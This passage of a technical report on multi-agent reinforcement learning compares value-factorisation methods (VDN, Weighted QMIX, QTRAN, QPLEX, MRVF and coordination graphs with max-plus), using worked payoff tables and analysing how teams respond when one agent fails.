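| **Agent 1 plays B** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |

VDN's fit gives the best cell in the game the lowest value, so the team plays B or C for a payoff of 0. This is relative overgeneralisation, and it happens because VDN scores each action by its average over the partner's actions. If agent 2 plays A, the fit also wrongly favours B over A for agent 1, with values of −4.89 for B and −6.22 for A, while the true payoffs are −12 and 8.

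Wang and colleagues prove that this averaging is what VDN does in general. In the simple case where every agent sees the state $s$, minimising the squared error against the targets $y$ gives

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[ y(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) \big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[ y(s, \mathbf{a}) \big] + w_i(s)$$

The first term is the average target when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ and its teammates act as they did in the training data. The second term is a baseline, the average target over everyone's actions. The $w_i$ in the last term can take any values that add up to zero, and they don't affect how any agent ranks its actions. In the A/B/C game with random play, the formula gives each agent −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11 for A and −4 + 2.22 = −1.78 for B. Adding the agents' utilities reproduces the table.

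Wang and colleagues interpret the formula as a way to assign credit, or decide how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. It compares an agent's action with what would have happened on average, as earlier methods did with "difference rewards", but the factor $(n-1)/n$ is new. If every joint action earns the same reward, a plain difference assigns each agent nothing, whereas VDN assigns each agent $1/n$ of the reward. The shares then add up to the whole reward, which Q-learning needs because the total has to match the target.

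The proof assumes that the agents chose their actions independently when the data were collected, that every action had a nonzero probability of being chosen, and that each agent's observation is enough to identify the state. The last condition rarely holds in practice, and according to the paper, a general formula without such assumptions is unlikely to exist.

### How the data decide what a sum learns

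VDN can learn different preferences in the same game, depending on the training data it averages over. An agent in the A/B/C game prefers A if its partner plays A more than 3/8 of the time. Suppose both agents already prefer A and explore with probability $\epsilon$. Each then plays A with probability $1 - 2\epsilon/3$, which exceeds 3/8 for any $\epsilon$ below 15/16, so the next fit prefers A again. If both prefer B instead, each plays A with probability $\epsilon/3$, which is at most 1/3, so the next fit avoids A again (both cases derived here).

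Wang and colleagues prove something similar for longer tasks. When $\epsilon$ is small enough and the team keeps collecting fresh data with its current policy, VDN has at least one set of values that its update leaves unchanged and that gives the optimal policy. The team can therefore stay at the optimum once it is there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. In the A/B/C game it probably won't, because training usually starts with $\epsilon = 1$. The first fit then gives B or C a higher value than A, and lowering $\epsilon$ widens the gap.

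VDN's values may not converge when it trains on a fixed set of data. Wang and colleagues construct a task with two states and two agents with two actions each, in which the values grow without limit from any starting point if the data come from uniformly random play and $\gamma$ is above 0.8. A neural-network version of VDN also diverged on this task. Collecting new data with $\epsilon$ at 0.1 or 0.01 kept the values stable. The researchers also trained VDN on stored data from nine SMAC maps, modified so that agents could see the full state. VDN did poorly, even though a VDN team had collected the data.

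### Is overgeneralisation a useful kind of caution?

Agents that avoid A have, in a sense, learned not to rely on their partners, which may make the team safer when one of them fails. This idea appeared earlier in cooperative coevolution, a family of methods in which separate populations each evolve one part of a solution, and each part is scored by how well it works with partners from the other populations.

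Wiegand (2003), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms*, found that these algorithms favour broad, mediocre peaks over narrow, high ones, even with infinite populations and perfect information. This is a defect if the goal is the best possible team, but Wiegand suggested that it could suit teams of robots, where a servo may fail and ruin a plan that needs every robot to be exact. Wiegand and Potter (2006), in *Robustness in Cooperative Coevolution*, presented such algorithms as optimisers of robustness, which find behaviours that are good, if not optimal, and that withstand changes in teammates.

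In the A/B/C game, B earns 1.33 more than A on average against a partner who acts uniformly at random, but the worst case is −12 for both (the figures in this paragraph are calculated here). The response gap is larger for the cautious team, which plans to play B. If one of its agents gets stuck on A, the team earns −12 when a good reply would have earned 8, a gap of 20. The gap is 12 for a team that plans to play A and has an agent stuck on B.

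This protection gives up a lot of reward when the partner is reliable. If the partner acts at random with probability $q$ and otherwise follows the plan, planning on A gives an average reward of $8 - 13.33q$ and planning on B gives $-4q$. B is therefore the better plan only if $q$ is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

Wiegand's argument works better for small slips. If a partner who means to play B can only slip to C, the team loses nothing, whereas it loses 20 when a partner slips from A to B or C. Even so, B becomes the better plan only if the slips happen more than 40 per cent of the time. I expect caution to help more in games where avoiding the risky action guarantees a safe payoff whatever the partner does. Predator-prey isn't such a game, because the whole team is penalised when one agent attacks alone. A healthy predator that has learned to hold back doesn't protect the team from a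 faulty one that attacks, and it also misses the catch the two could have made.

Overgeneralisation protects against partners that behave like those in the training data, but gives no guarantee against an adversarial agent. Robust variants of VDN and QMIX are meant to provide one by changing the training target.

### Weighting the good joint actions

If averaging is the problem, one remedy is to give good partners more weight. Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004), in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*, score each candidate by a weighted average of its reward with the partners it happens to meet (weight $1 - \delta$) and its reward with its ideal partner (weight $\delta$). In the A/B/C game with random partners, any $\delta$ above 1/7 would make A score higher than B (calculated here). Panait et al. computed the ideal partner directly, which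 was easy in their test problems but is rarely possible in real ones. Even with the ideal partner known, the $\delta$ that the search needed depended strongly on the problem.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) apply a related idea to monotonic factorisation in *Weighted QMIX*. They first study an idealised QMIX that finds the closest monotonic fit with all joint actions weighted equally, and argue that it chooses badly because of this equal weighting. For the A/B/C game, their example, they give a fit that assigns −12 to A/A and the correct value to every other joint action.

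That fit has a squared error of $20^2 = 400$, so it isn't the closest one (checked here). A fit with 8 for A/A and −6 in the other eight cells is also monotonic, ranks A/A first, and has an error of $8 \times 6^2 = 288$. Their general point does hold in a slightly different game. With a payoff of 6 for A/A, every monotonic fit that ranks A/A first still has an error of at least 288, while a fit with −8.4 in all five cells that involve A, and 0 elsewhere, has an error of 259.2, so the closest fit ranks the wrong joint action first. In the original game, the corresponding fit has −8 in those five cells and an error of 320, which is close enough to the best that a network trained in small steps could well end up there.

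Weighted QMIX multiplies each squared error by a weight:

$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} w(s, \mathbf{a}) \big( Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) \big)^2$$

Under "central" weighting, the best joint action has weight 1 and all others have a smaller weight $\alpha$. Finding the best joint action would require searching all of them, so the practical version uses an approximation. "Optimistic" weighting gives weight 1 to any joint action whose value $Q_{tot}$ currently underestimates, since it might turn out to be the best, and $\alpha$ to the rest. With $\alpha = 0.1$, central weighting corrects the fit in the game where the reward for A/A is 6. The fit that ranks A/A first now has a loss of 28.8, and any fit that ranks another joint action first has a loss of at least 29.4 (also calculated here).

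The weighting makes $Q_{tot}$ more accurate for the best joint action, but Rashid and colleagues note that it is likely to be less accurate for joint actions with a low weight, and those are the ones a team takes when an agent fails. In the repaired game, $Q_{tot}$ is exact for A/A and equals −6 in all eight other cells, where the true values are −12 or 0. If agent 2 gets stuck on B, $Q_{tot}$ is the same whether agent 1 plays A or B, although the true values differ by 12. Agent 1's utilities favour A, so the team gets −12. An attacker who used this $Q_{tot}$ to look for the most harmful action would also be unable to tell the −12 cells from the 0 cells.

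During training, Weighted QMIX also learns a second joint value, $\hat{Q}^*$, which has no monotonic restriction, and uses it to compute the targets. In the idealised setting, $\hat{Q}^*$ converges to the true values, including those of replies to a failed teammate. But the agents no longer have $\hat{Q}^*$ once training ends.

### How far the weighting helps

Rashid and colleagues state that for any joint action-value, some positive $\alpha$ makes both weightings recover the best joint action. Tao and colleagues dispute this for central weighting. They give a game in which no $\alpha$ keeps the team at the optimum.

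A variant of the A/B/C game, constructed here, shows how that can happen. It adds a fourth action D with the same payoffs as B and C, and lowers the payoff of A/A to 1. The closest monotonic fit that ranks A/A first sets the other 15 cells to −4.8, for a weighted error of $518.4\alpha$. A different monotonic fit makes agent 1 prefer A and agent 2 avoid it. This fit is wrong only in the three cells where agent 1 plays A and agent 2 doesn't. It assigns them 1 instead of −12, for a weighted error of $3 \times 13^2 \alpha = 507\alpha$. Reducing $\alpha$ shrinks both errors in the same proportion, so the fit that ranks A/A first always has the larger error.

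In practice the weighting often helps. In the predator-prey task with eight agents and a penalty of 2 for attacking alone, QMIX never reached a positive test reward, while both weighted versions solved the task. They also performed better than QMIX with long exploration on SMAC. When Rashid and colleagues lowered $\epsilon$ over a million steps instead of 50,000, both weighted versions clearly beat QMIX on two of the easier maps. On a map with 24 agents, QMIX failed under the longer schedule, while the weighted versions succeeded under both. This fits the theory, since more exploration fills the data with poor joint actions, and unweighted QMIX has to use its limited flexibility to fit them.

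On the corridor map, by contrast, only QMIX with long exploration won any battles. Changing the architecture of $\hat{Q}^*$ considerably improved the weighted versions' results, so this extra network seems to have been at least partly responsible for their failure.

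## QTRAN and QPLEX: wider factorisations

QTRAN and QPLEX drop monotonicity and keep only IGM, so they can rank A/A first in the A/B/C game, where VDN and QMIX fail. But they lose the best-reply property of monotonic values, so their utilities identify the best joint plan but are a poor guide to what an agent should do when a teammate departs from it.

### How QTRAN separates value from choice

In VDN and QMIX, one function both estimates the value of a joint action and determines what each agent does. QTRAN uses separate networks for the two tasks. A joint network estimates $Q_{tot}$ without a monotonicity constraint. QTRAN also adds up the agents' utilities, as VDN does, but this sum has to match $Q_{tot}$ only at the agents' greedy actions. A third network supplies a correction $V(\mathbf{h})$, which depends on the histories but not on the actions.

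Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ be the joint action in which every agent takes its highest-utility action. Son and colleagues require that

$$\sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \ \begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The correction is there because each utility depends on one agent's partial view, so the sum may sit at the wrong level. If every agent sees the full state, $V$ can be zero. IGM follows in three steps:

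$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i, \bar{a}_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) \ \ge\ \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) \ \ge\ Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$$

The equality follows from the first case of the condition. The middle step holds because each $\bar{a}_i$ maximises agent $i$'s utility, and the last step follows from the second case.

Amato warns that this proof shows only that QTRAN satisfies IGM, not that it can represent every joint value for which IGM is possible. The QTRAN paper's supplement contains a partial converse: utilities that satisfy IGM also satisfy the condition once they are all multiplied by a small enough positive number. The network used in practice is less general, because it builds the joint value from a sum of features shared with the agents' networks. Son and colleagues accept this loss of expressive power so that training scales to more agents.

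Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L_{td} = \big(Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - y\big)^2, \qquad L_{opt} = \Big(\sum_i Q_i(h_i, \bar{a}_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - \hat{Q}_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}})\Big)^2$$

$$L_{nopt} = \Big(\min\Big[\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V(\mathbf{h}) - \hat{Q}_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}),\ 0\Big]\Big)^2$$

The first is the usual Q-learning loss, and the other two are the consistency losses. $L_{opt}$ penalises any difference between the sum and the joint value at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, and $L_{nopt}$ penalises the sum only where it falls below the joint value. The hat means that these two losses update the utilities and $V$ but not the joint network.

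QTRAN therefore satisfies IGM only as far as training drives the consistency losses to zero, whereas VDN and QMIX satisfy it by construction.

### The fit of the A/B/C game

From random play, Son and colleagues obtained the following values. Each cell gives the sum of the utilities and then the joint network's estimate.

| Sum / joint network | Agent 2 plays A (4.16) | Agent 2 plays B (2.29) | Agent 2 plays C (2.29) |
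|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A (3.84)** | 8.00 / 8.00 | 6.13 / −12.02 | 6.12 / −12.02 |
| **Agent 1 plays B (−2.06)** | 2.10 / −12.00 | 0.23 / 0.00 | 0.23 / 0.00 |
| **Agent 1 plays C (−2.25)** | 1.92 / −12.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / −0.01 |

The joint network has learned the payoffs almost exactly, and the sum equals the network's estimate at A/A and exceeds it everywhere else. Both agents choose A and earn 8. Son and colleagues also tried 310 random games with three actions per agent. QTRAN found the best joint action in all of them, while VDN and QMIX both did worse in 177.

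Suppose agent 2 gets stuck on B. The middle column of sums is 6.13, 0.23 and 0.04, so agent 1's utilities still favour A by a wide margin. Agent 1 plays A, the team gets −12, and the response gap is 12, as before.

The condition allows this because, away from $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, the sum is only an upper bound on the joint value, so a reply with a bound of 6.13 can be worth −12. The rescaling argument supports a stronger conclusion, which is drawn here and not in the paper. When there is a single best joint action, any utilities that rank each agent's part of it first satisfy the condition once they are small enough, however they rank the other actions. The action with an agent's second-highest utility may therefore be a poor fallback.

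The joint network, by contrast, has the correct values in its middle column, −12.02 for A and 0.00 for B and C. A tester can use them to measure the response gap, here 12.02. QMIX's learned values always give a gap of zero, so they can't provide this measurement. But the agents don't keep the joint network after training, and to use it agent 1 would also have to know that agent 2 had chosen B.

In larger teams, even the joint network may be unreliable about how the other agents should reply to one agent's mistake, because its training data contain few such replies. With eight agents, six actions each and $\epsilon = 0.05$, for every example in which a particular second agent switches to a given action in response to a mistake, there are 115 in which all the others keep to the plan (calculated here).

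### A stricter condition: QTRAN-alt

Son and colleagues found the inequality too loose for a different reason. The sum for a poor joint action can lie close to the sum for the best one, which makes learning slow or unstable. Their variant QTRAN-alt replaces the inequality with

$$\min_{a_i} \Big[ \sum_{k} Q_k(h_k, a_k) + V(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \Big] = 0$$

for every agent $i$ and every combination of the other agents' actions. Whatever the others do, at least one of agent $i$'s actions must make the bound exact. Checking this requires the joint value of each of an agent's actions with the others' actions fixed, so QTRAN-alt uses a network that outputs all of them at once.

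The supplement applies the stricter condition to the A/B/C game. Agent 1's utility for B falls from −2.06 to −2.29 and its utility for C from −2.25 to about −2.3, and nothing else changes. With agent 2 stuck on B, the sums become 6.13 for A and roughly zero for B and C. The values for B and C are now exact, but A still ranks first, and choosing it earns −12. The stricter condition makes some entry in the column exact, but it does not make the best entry rank highest, because no sum of separate utilities can rank A first in one column and B first in another.

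The supplement also argues that whenever some utilities satisfy the looser condition, other utilities satisfy the stricter one. The argument works for two agents but can fail for three (checked here). Suppose that three agents earn 10 if all play their first action, 9 if all play their second, and 0 otherwise. The sum of utilities must be at least 9 when all three switch to their second action, so it is also at least 9 when only one or two switch, where the true value is 0. If agent 1 has switched and agent 3 hasn't, neither of agent 2's actions makes the bound exact.

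QTRAN-alt can still help as a training method. In the task with four predators and the highest penalty, plain QTRAN never reached a positive reward in ten million steps, while QTRAN-alt's reward kept rising. However, *QTRAN++* (Son et al., 2020) cites experiments in which plain QTRAN did better than QTRAN-alt on SMAC. QTRAN-alt also needs more computation because it makes extra value estimates.

### QPLEX builds IGM into the network

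Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, wanted the same freedom without relying on penalties. Their method starts from each agent's advantage, the amount by which an action's utility falls short of the agent's best:

$$A_i(h_i, a_i) = Q_i(h_i, a_i) - \max_{a_i'} Q_i(h_i, a_i') \ \le\ 0$$

The joint value is a baseline plus a weighted sum of these shortfalls:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = V_{tot}(\mathbf{h}) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0$$

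The full method first rescales each agent's values using central information, a step that the formula here absorbs into $V_{tot}$ and $\lambda_i$. If every agent acts greedily, all advantages are zero and the joint value is $V_{tot}$. If any agent deviates, its advantage is negative and its weight is positive, so the joint value is lower. IGM therefore holds throughout training, even in its strict version.

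QPLEX computes each agent's weight from the whole joint action, using a network component called an attention module. If the weights did not depend on the actions, QPLEX would be a weighted form of VDN. Because they do, the amount by which one agent's deviation lowers the joint value can depend on what the other agents do.

Wang and colleagues prove that, with large enough networks, QPLEX can represent every joint value that satisfies IGM. Their proof chooses weights that reproduce any given shortfall $A_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) = Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) - V_{tot}$. If $m$ agents deviate, setting $\lambda_i = A_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) / (m A_i(a_i))$ for each of them is enough. This formula corrects the published one, which divides by the total number of agents instead of $m$ and so gives the right total only when every agent deviates.

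On the A/B/C game, QPLEX learned a value of 8.0 for A/A, values between −12.2 and −12.1 when exactly one agent plays A, and 0 elsewhere. It also found A/A in a harder version where the reward for B/B and C/C is 6, while QMIX and VDN did not.

### IGM without a best reply

A smaller game, constructed for this report, shows what IGM leaves out.

| | Agent 2 plays M | Agent 2 plays N |
|---|---|---|
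| **Agent 1 plays M** | 10 | 5 |
| **Agent 1 plays N** | 9 | 8 |

The best joint action is M/M, and giving each agent a utility of 5 for M and 4 for N satisfies IGM. If agent 2 fails and plays N, the team gets 5 if agent 1 stays with M and 8 if it switches to N. If agent 1 stays, the team loses 5 points, of which 2 are unavoidable and 3 are the response gap.

With these utilities, each agent's advantage is 0 for M and −1 for N. QPLEX can represent the game exactly with $V_{tot} = 10$. QTRAN's sum, with $V = 0$, satisfies even the stricter condition of QTRAN-alt.

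| Agent 1 / agent 2 | True value | QPLEX | QTRAN's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| M / M | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| M / N | 5 | 10 − 5 × 1 | 9 |
| N / M | 9 | 10 − 1 × 1 | 9 |
| N / N | 8 | 10 − 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 | 8 |

In the QPLEX column, the weight on agent 2's deviation is 5 if agent 1 stays with M and 1 if agent 1 also plays N. Agent 1 needs this difference, but it is in the weights, which the agents don't have during execution, so agent 1 keeps a single ranking with M on top. The response gap has no upper limit either. Replacing the payoff of 5 with −1,000 raises the weight to 1,010 but changes neither the utilities nor the plan.

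The less expressive methods can do better here (the rest of this comparison is also derived here). With uniformly random training data, the closest monotonic fit assigns 9.5 to both M/M and N/M and is exact in the other two cells, so agent 1 prefers N. Agent 1 also prefers N under VDN, because N averages 8.5 against 7.5 for M. With either method, the team plans N/M and earns 9, one point less than the best. If agent 2 then fails, the team gets 8, and N is still agent 1's best reply. The QPLEX team has the higher average only if agent 2 fails less than a quarter of the time.

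But this protection depends on the training data. If agent 2 prefers M and exploration falls, agent 1 encounters fewer failures. VDN's fit switches to M/M once $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, and the closest monotonic fit switches below 0.2. At the usual final $\epsilon$ of 0.05, all these methods plan M/M and have the same response gap of 3.

### QTRAN and QPLEX on larger tasks

QTRAN worked as designed in predator-prey. With a low penalty for trying to catch prey alone, it learned faster than VDN and QMIX, and all three ended with high rewards. With four predators and higher penalties, the VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey.

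QTRAN did much worse on SMAC. Wang and colleagues compared seven methods on 17 StarCraft maps, and QTRAN had the worst overall results. They suggest that its soft version of IGM caused this. Agents collect their own training data by acting greedily most of the time, so when their utilities don't yet match the joint value, much of the data comes from poor play. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over the maps, was at least 10 percentage points above every other method's.

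In *QTRAN++*, Son and colleagues traced the problem to how QTRAN trains and made three changes:

- When the sum is too high everywhere, plain QTRAN lowers it only at the greedy joint action. QTRAN++ also pushes the sum for other joint actions below the greedy value. If it samples a joint action that looks better than the greedy one, it fits the sum to that value exactly.
- The joint value and the sum now adapt to each other. Part of the joint network is monotonic in the utilities, which nudges the two towards the same greedy choice.
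- Each agent gets its own version of the sum, in which its utility has a fixed weight of 1. With QMIX's state-dependent weights, an agent that can't see the state may end up with utilities that suit only one of the possible states.

QTRAN++ had the highest win rates overall in ten SMAC scenarios. In some scenarios, agents were penalised for taking damage, and QMIX's units sometimes learned to flee while QTRAN++'s units fought. Removing any one of QTRAN++'s changes to QTRAN lowered performance on at least one map. None of these changes affects the argument about faults, because the sum for a deviation still only has to lie between its true value and the greedy value.

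### Why a complete method can still get stuck

QPLEX's completeness means that some setting of its parameters gives the right values, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting. Wang and colleagues also used small networks on SMAC, because larger attention modules were harder to train.

Tao and colleagues analysed where training can converge. Many of these methods use the current greedy joint action inside the loss, for instance in QPLEX's maxima, so the loss changes whenever that action does. They therefore treat training as a sequence of transitions between greedy actions. Each transition fixes a greedy action, minimises the resulting loss, and finds which action is greedy afterwards. They call an action stable if at least one minimum of the loss keeps it greedy, and strongly stable if every minimum does. A method is sure to find the optimal joint action only if that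 action is strongly stable and no other action is stable.

QPLEX fails the second requirement. Tao and colleagues give games in which it has suboptimal stable points, including one that QMIX solves easily. Applying their gradient conditions to the A/B/C game shows how this can happen (derived here). Suppose both agents currently prefer B and all joint actions are equally common in the data. QPLEX can't give A/A a higher value than B/B, because deviations only subtract. Its best fit assigns 4 to both, with the weights at A/A shrunk to zero and every other cell exact. The errors of −4 and +4 cancel in the baseline, and the zero weights stop any error from reaching the utilities for A. Training therefore stays at this point, and the team plays B/B for a reward of 0.

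QPLEX did find A/A in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Their implementation for online training blocks part of the gradient, which would make the error at A/A raise both agents' utilities for A. If they also blocked it in this experiment, that may explain the result, but a lucky starting point could too.

The two papers also disagree about SMAC. In Tao and colleagues' tests, QPLEX was among the best methods in one scenario and among the worst in three, while QMIX was among the best in three and the worst in one. They argue that SMAC is nearly monotonic, because a unit's action in a single step mostly affects only the damage that unit deals, so extra expressiveness helps little. The two groups trained differently. Wang and colleagues updated the networks twice per episode, and Tao and colleagues changed the reward so that teams couldn't profit from letting enemies heal. It is unclear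 which of these differences matters most.

### Several rounds before each action

Tao and colleagues' own method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), gives up on finding the optimum in one pass. The first round is an ordinary monotonic fit with a greedy joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^1$. In each later round $k$, the mixing network learns only how much a joint action improves on the previous choice:

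$$\max\big\{ \hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \hat{Q}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{k-1}),\ 0 \big\}$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is a separate, unrestricted joint value. Every joint action no better than the previous choice has the lowest possible target, 0. Tao and colleagues prove that an idealised QMIX can't settle on such an action if exploration is rare enough and replaces the whole joint action at once. Each round therefore improves on the last until the team reaches the optimum, and the team stops when $\hat{Q}$ shows no further gain. In the A/B/C game, if the first round settles on B/B, the second-round targets are 8 for A/A and 0 elsewhere. This table is monotonic, so the agents find A/A (worked out here).

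In predator-prey with eight agents and a penalty of 5 for attempting a capture alone, the other methods learned to avoid captures, while MRVF still earned a high reward. On SMAC, MRVF was among the best methods in six scenarios and never among the worst, although it did only slightly better than with a single round. On SMACv2 it was about level with QMIX. It struggled in random games with five agents and eight actions each, where good joint actions were too rare to find.

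MRVF also departs from separate execution. Before each action, every agent needs the whole team's choices from the previous round, and the stopping rule needs $\hat{Q}$, which took the true state as an input on all but two of the SMAC maps. This makes the comparison with QMIX uneven, but it also lets healthy agents see what a teammate is about to do and judge it using a joint value, which QTRAN and QPLEX agents cannot do.

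Whether this helps against a fault depends on what the faulty agent reports. In an example worked out here, both agents choose B in the first round of the A/B/C game, and agent 2's motor is jammed on B. If agent 2 reports B again in the second round while agent 1 proposes A, $\hat{Q}$ gives A/B −12, so the team keeps B/B and earns 0. If agent 2 instead reports A, the action its network selects, the team accepts A/A. Agent 2 still plays B, and the team gets −12 instead of the 0 it would have earned by stopping after the first round.

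## Coordination graphs and deep coordination graphs

In MRVF, the agents exchange their choices before they act. Coordination graphs, an idea more than twenty years older, use a similar exchange. Each agent still has a utility, but connected agents also share a payoff function, a learned score for their joint action. The agents pass messages along the connections to find the joint action with the highest total score. A payoff function can represent a game like A/B/C directly. The agents can also still use it after training, unlike QTRAN's joint network and QPLEX's weights, which are available only during training.

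### Utilities and payoffs

Guestrin, Koller and Parr introduced coordination graphs in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, for teams planning in a known environment. Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr (2002) adapted them in *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* for teams that have to learn from experience. Their example is the manager of one section of a warehouse. The value of this manager's decisions depends directly on the section's stock and the prices set by the sales manager, but depends on the customer support team only through its effect on the sales manager. The joint action-value can therefore be written as a sum of local functions that each involve a few agents. The coordination graph has an edge between any two agents that appear in the same function.

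Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, concentrate on functions of one or two agents. Written with histories, as later methods do, the joint value is

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} Q_i(h_i, a_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} Q_{ij}(h_i, h_j, a_i, a_j)$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $Q_{ij}$ is the payoff function of agents $i$ and $j$. Without edges, this is VDN. At the other extreme, a single "hyper-edge" connects all the agents, and its payoff function is the full joint action-value. The table (calculated here) shows how many scores a team of eight agents with six actions each needs in one situation.

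| Graph | Payoff functions | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| No edges (VDN) | 0 | 48 |
| Line | 7 | 300 |
| Every pair connected | 28 | 1,056 |
| One hyper-edge | 1 | 1,679,616 |

Connecting every pair takes 22 times as many scores as VDN, but about 1,600 times fewer than the full joint value.

Pairwise payoff functions can't represent every joint value function. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) gives the example of a target whose fate depends on three agents attacking at once. Kok and Vlassis point out that adding an artificial agent can reduce such a function to pairs. But this agent needs one action for every combination of the three agents' actions, which is 216 if each has six, so its number of actions grows exponentially with the number of agents it connects.

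### Eliminating agents one at a time

An agent with two neighbours can't simply take the action that looks best on one edge, since it may do badly on the other. Guestrin and colleagues solve this with variable elimination. In their example, four agents form a ring with edges 1–2, 2–4, 1–3 and 3–4. Agent 4 appears in only two payoff functions, so the team can first work out its best reply to every pair of actions by agents 2 and 3:

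$$f_4(a_2, a_3) = \max_{a_4} \big[ Q_{24}(a_2, a_4) + Q_{34}(a_3, a_4) \big]$$

The new function $f_4$ replaces agent 4 and its two edges. The team removes agents 3 and 2 in the same way, and agent 1 picks its best action. The others then look up their best replies in the reverse order of their removal.

This always finds the greedy joint action, but $f_4$ connects agents 2 and 3, which had no edge between them before. In a dense graph, each removal tends to create a function of more agents, and the function's table grows exponentially with the number of agents it depends on.

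Kok and Vlassis measured computation time on random graphs with 15 agents. With five actions each and about five neighbours per agent, elimination took 23.8 seconds on average to choose one joint action, while their alternative, max-plus, took 10 milliseconds. With ten actions, the times were 340 seconds and 32 milliseconds. The 340 seconds understates elimination's time, because it ran out of memory on 466 of the 700 densest graphs. Elimination was faster only when agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. The hardware is twenty years old, so the ratios matter more than the absolute times.

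### The max-plus algorithm

In max-plus, neighbours repeatedly send each other short lists of numbers. Agent $i$'s message to agent $j$ has one entry for each action of agent $j$:

$$\mu_{ij}(a_j) = \max_{a_i} \Big[ Q_i(a_i) + Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j) + \sum_{k \in N(i) \setminus j} \mu_{ki}(a_i) \Big] - c_{ij}$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of agent $i$'s neighbours, and the notation omits the histories for brevity. The entry estimates the most that agent $i$'s side of the graph can contribute if agent $j$ takes action $a_j$. The sum leaves out agent $j$'s own message, which would otherwise come back to it as if it were new information. Subtracting the constant $c_{ij}$, the average of the entries, keeps the numbers small and doesn't change which actions are chosen.

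After the last round, each agent adds up its utility and its incoming messages and takes the action with the highest total:

$$g_i(a_i) = Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{k \in N(i)} \mu_{ki}(a_i), \qquad a_i^* = \arg\max_{a_i} g_i(a_i)$$

### Three agents in a chain

Suppose three predators stand in a row (an example constructed for this report). Agent 1 is next to a prey on the left, agent 3 is next to a prey on the right, and each can catch or wait. Agent 2, in the middle, can go left or right to help. A joint catch earns 6 on the left and 10 on the right, trying to catch alone earns −2, and waiting earns 0. Agent 2 also has a utility of 1 for going left, and all other utilities are zero. The graph has edges 1–2 and 2–3.

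All messages start at zero, every agent sends at the same time, and $c_{ij}$ is zero throughout.

| Message | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 to agent 2 | left 6, right 0 | left 6, right 0 |
| Agent 3 to agent 2 | left 0, right 10 | left 0, right 10 |
| Agent 2 to agent 1 | catch 7, wait 1 | catch 8, wait 10 |
| Agent 2 to agent 3 | catch 10, wait 1 | catch 10, wait 7 |

Agent 1's message contains one value for each of agent 2's actions. If agent 2 goes left, agent 1 does best to catch, which gives 6. If agent 2 goes right, agent 1 does best to wait, which gives 0.

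After the first round, agent 2 compares $1 + 6 + 0 = 7$ for left with $0 + 0 + 10 = 10$ for right, and would go right. But agent 1 would still try to catch, because agent 2 sent its first message before hearing about the prey on the right. If the team acted now, it would get $10 - 2 = 8$. In the second round, agent 2's message includes agent 3's report, and agent 1's total for waiting rises to 10, compared with 8 for catching. Agent 1 then waits and the team gets 10, the best of its eight joint actions, and further rounds change nothing.

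Max-plus always settles like this on a tree, which is a graph without cycles, after enough rounds for information to cross it. Each total $g_i(a_i)$ is then the highest joint value the team can reach if agent $i$ takes $a_i$. If several joint actions tie for best, the agents still have to agree on one. In the matching game, where two agents earn 1 for choosing the same side, both sides have a total of 1 for each agent, so the agents could choose different sides. Kok and Vlassis prevent this by having the agents announce their choices in a fixed order.

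On a tree, these totals also give the unavoidable part of the loss when a faulty agent $j$ plays $b$, which is $g_j(a_j^*) - g_j(b)$ (this connection to faults is this report's own). Agent 3's totals are 10 for catching and 7 for waiting, so if a fault leaves it able only to wait, the unavoidable loss is 3. If the others keep to the plan, with agent 1 waiting and agent 2 going right, the team gets 0, so the response gap is $7 - 0 = 7$.

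### Graphs with cycles

If the graph has a cycle, an agent's message eventually comes back to it as part of its neighbours' messages. This can cause problems, as in an example worked out for this report with three identical agents connected in a triangle. Each agent receives a reward of 0.5 for playing X and nothing for playing Y, and each edge adds 1 if its two agents choose differently. The best joint action has two agents playing X and one playing Y, for a total of 3.

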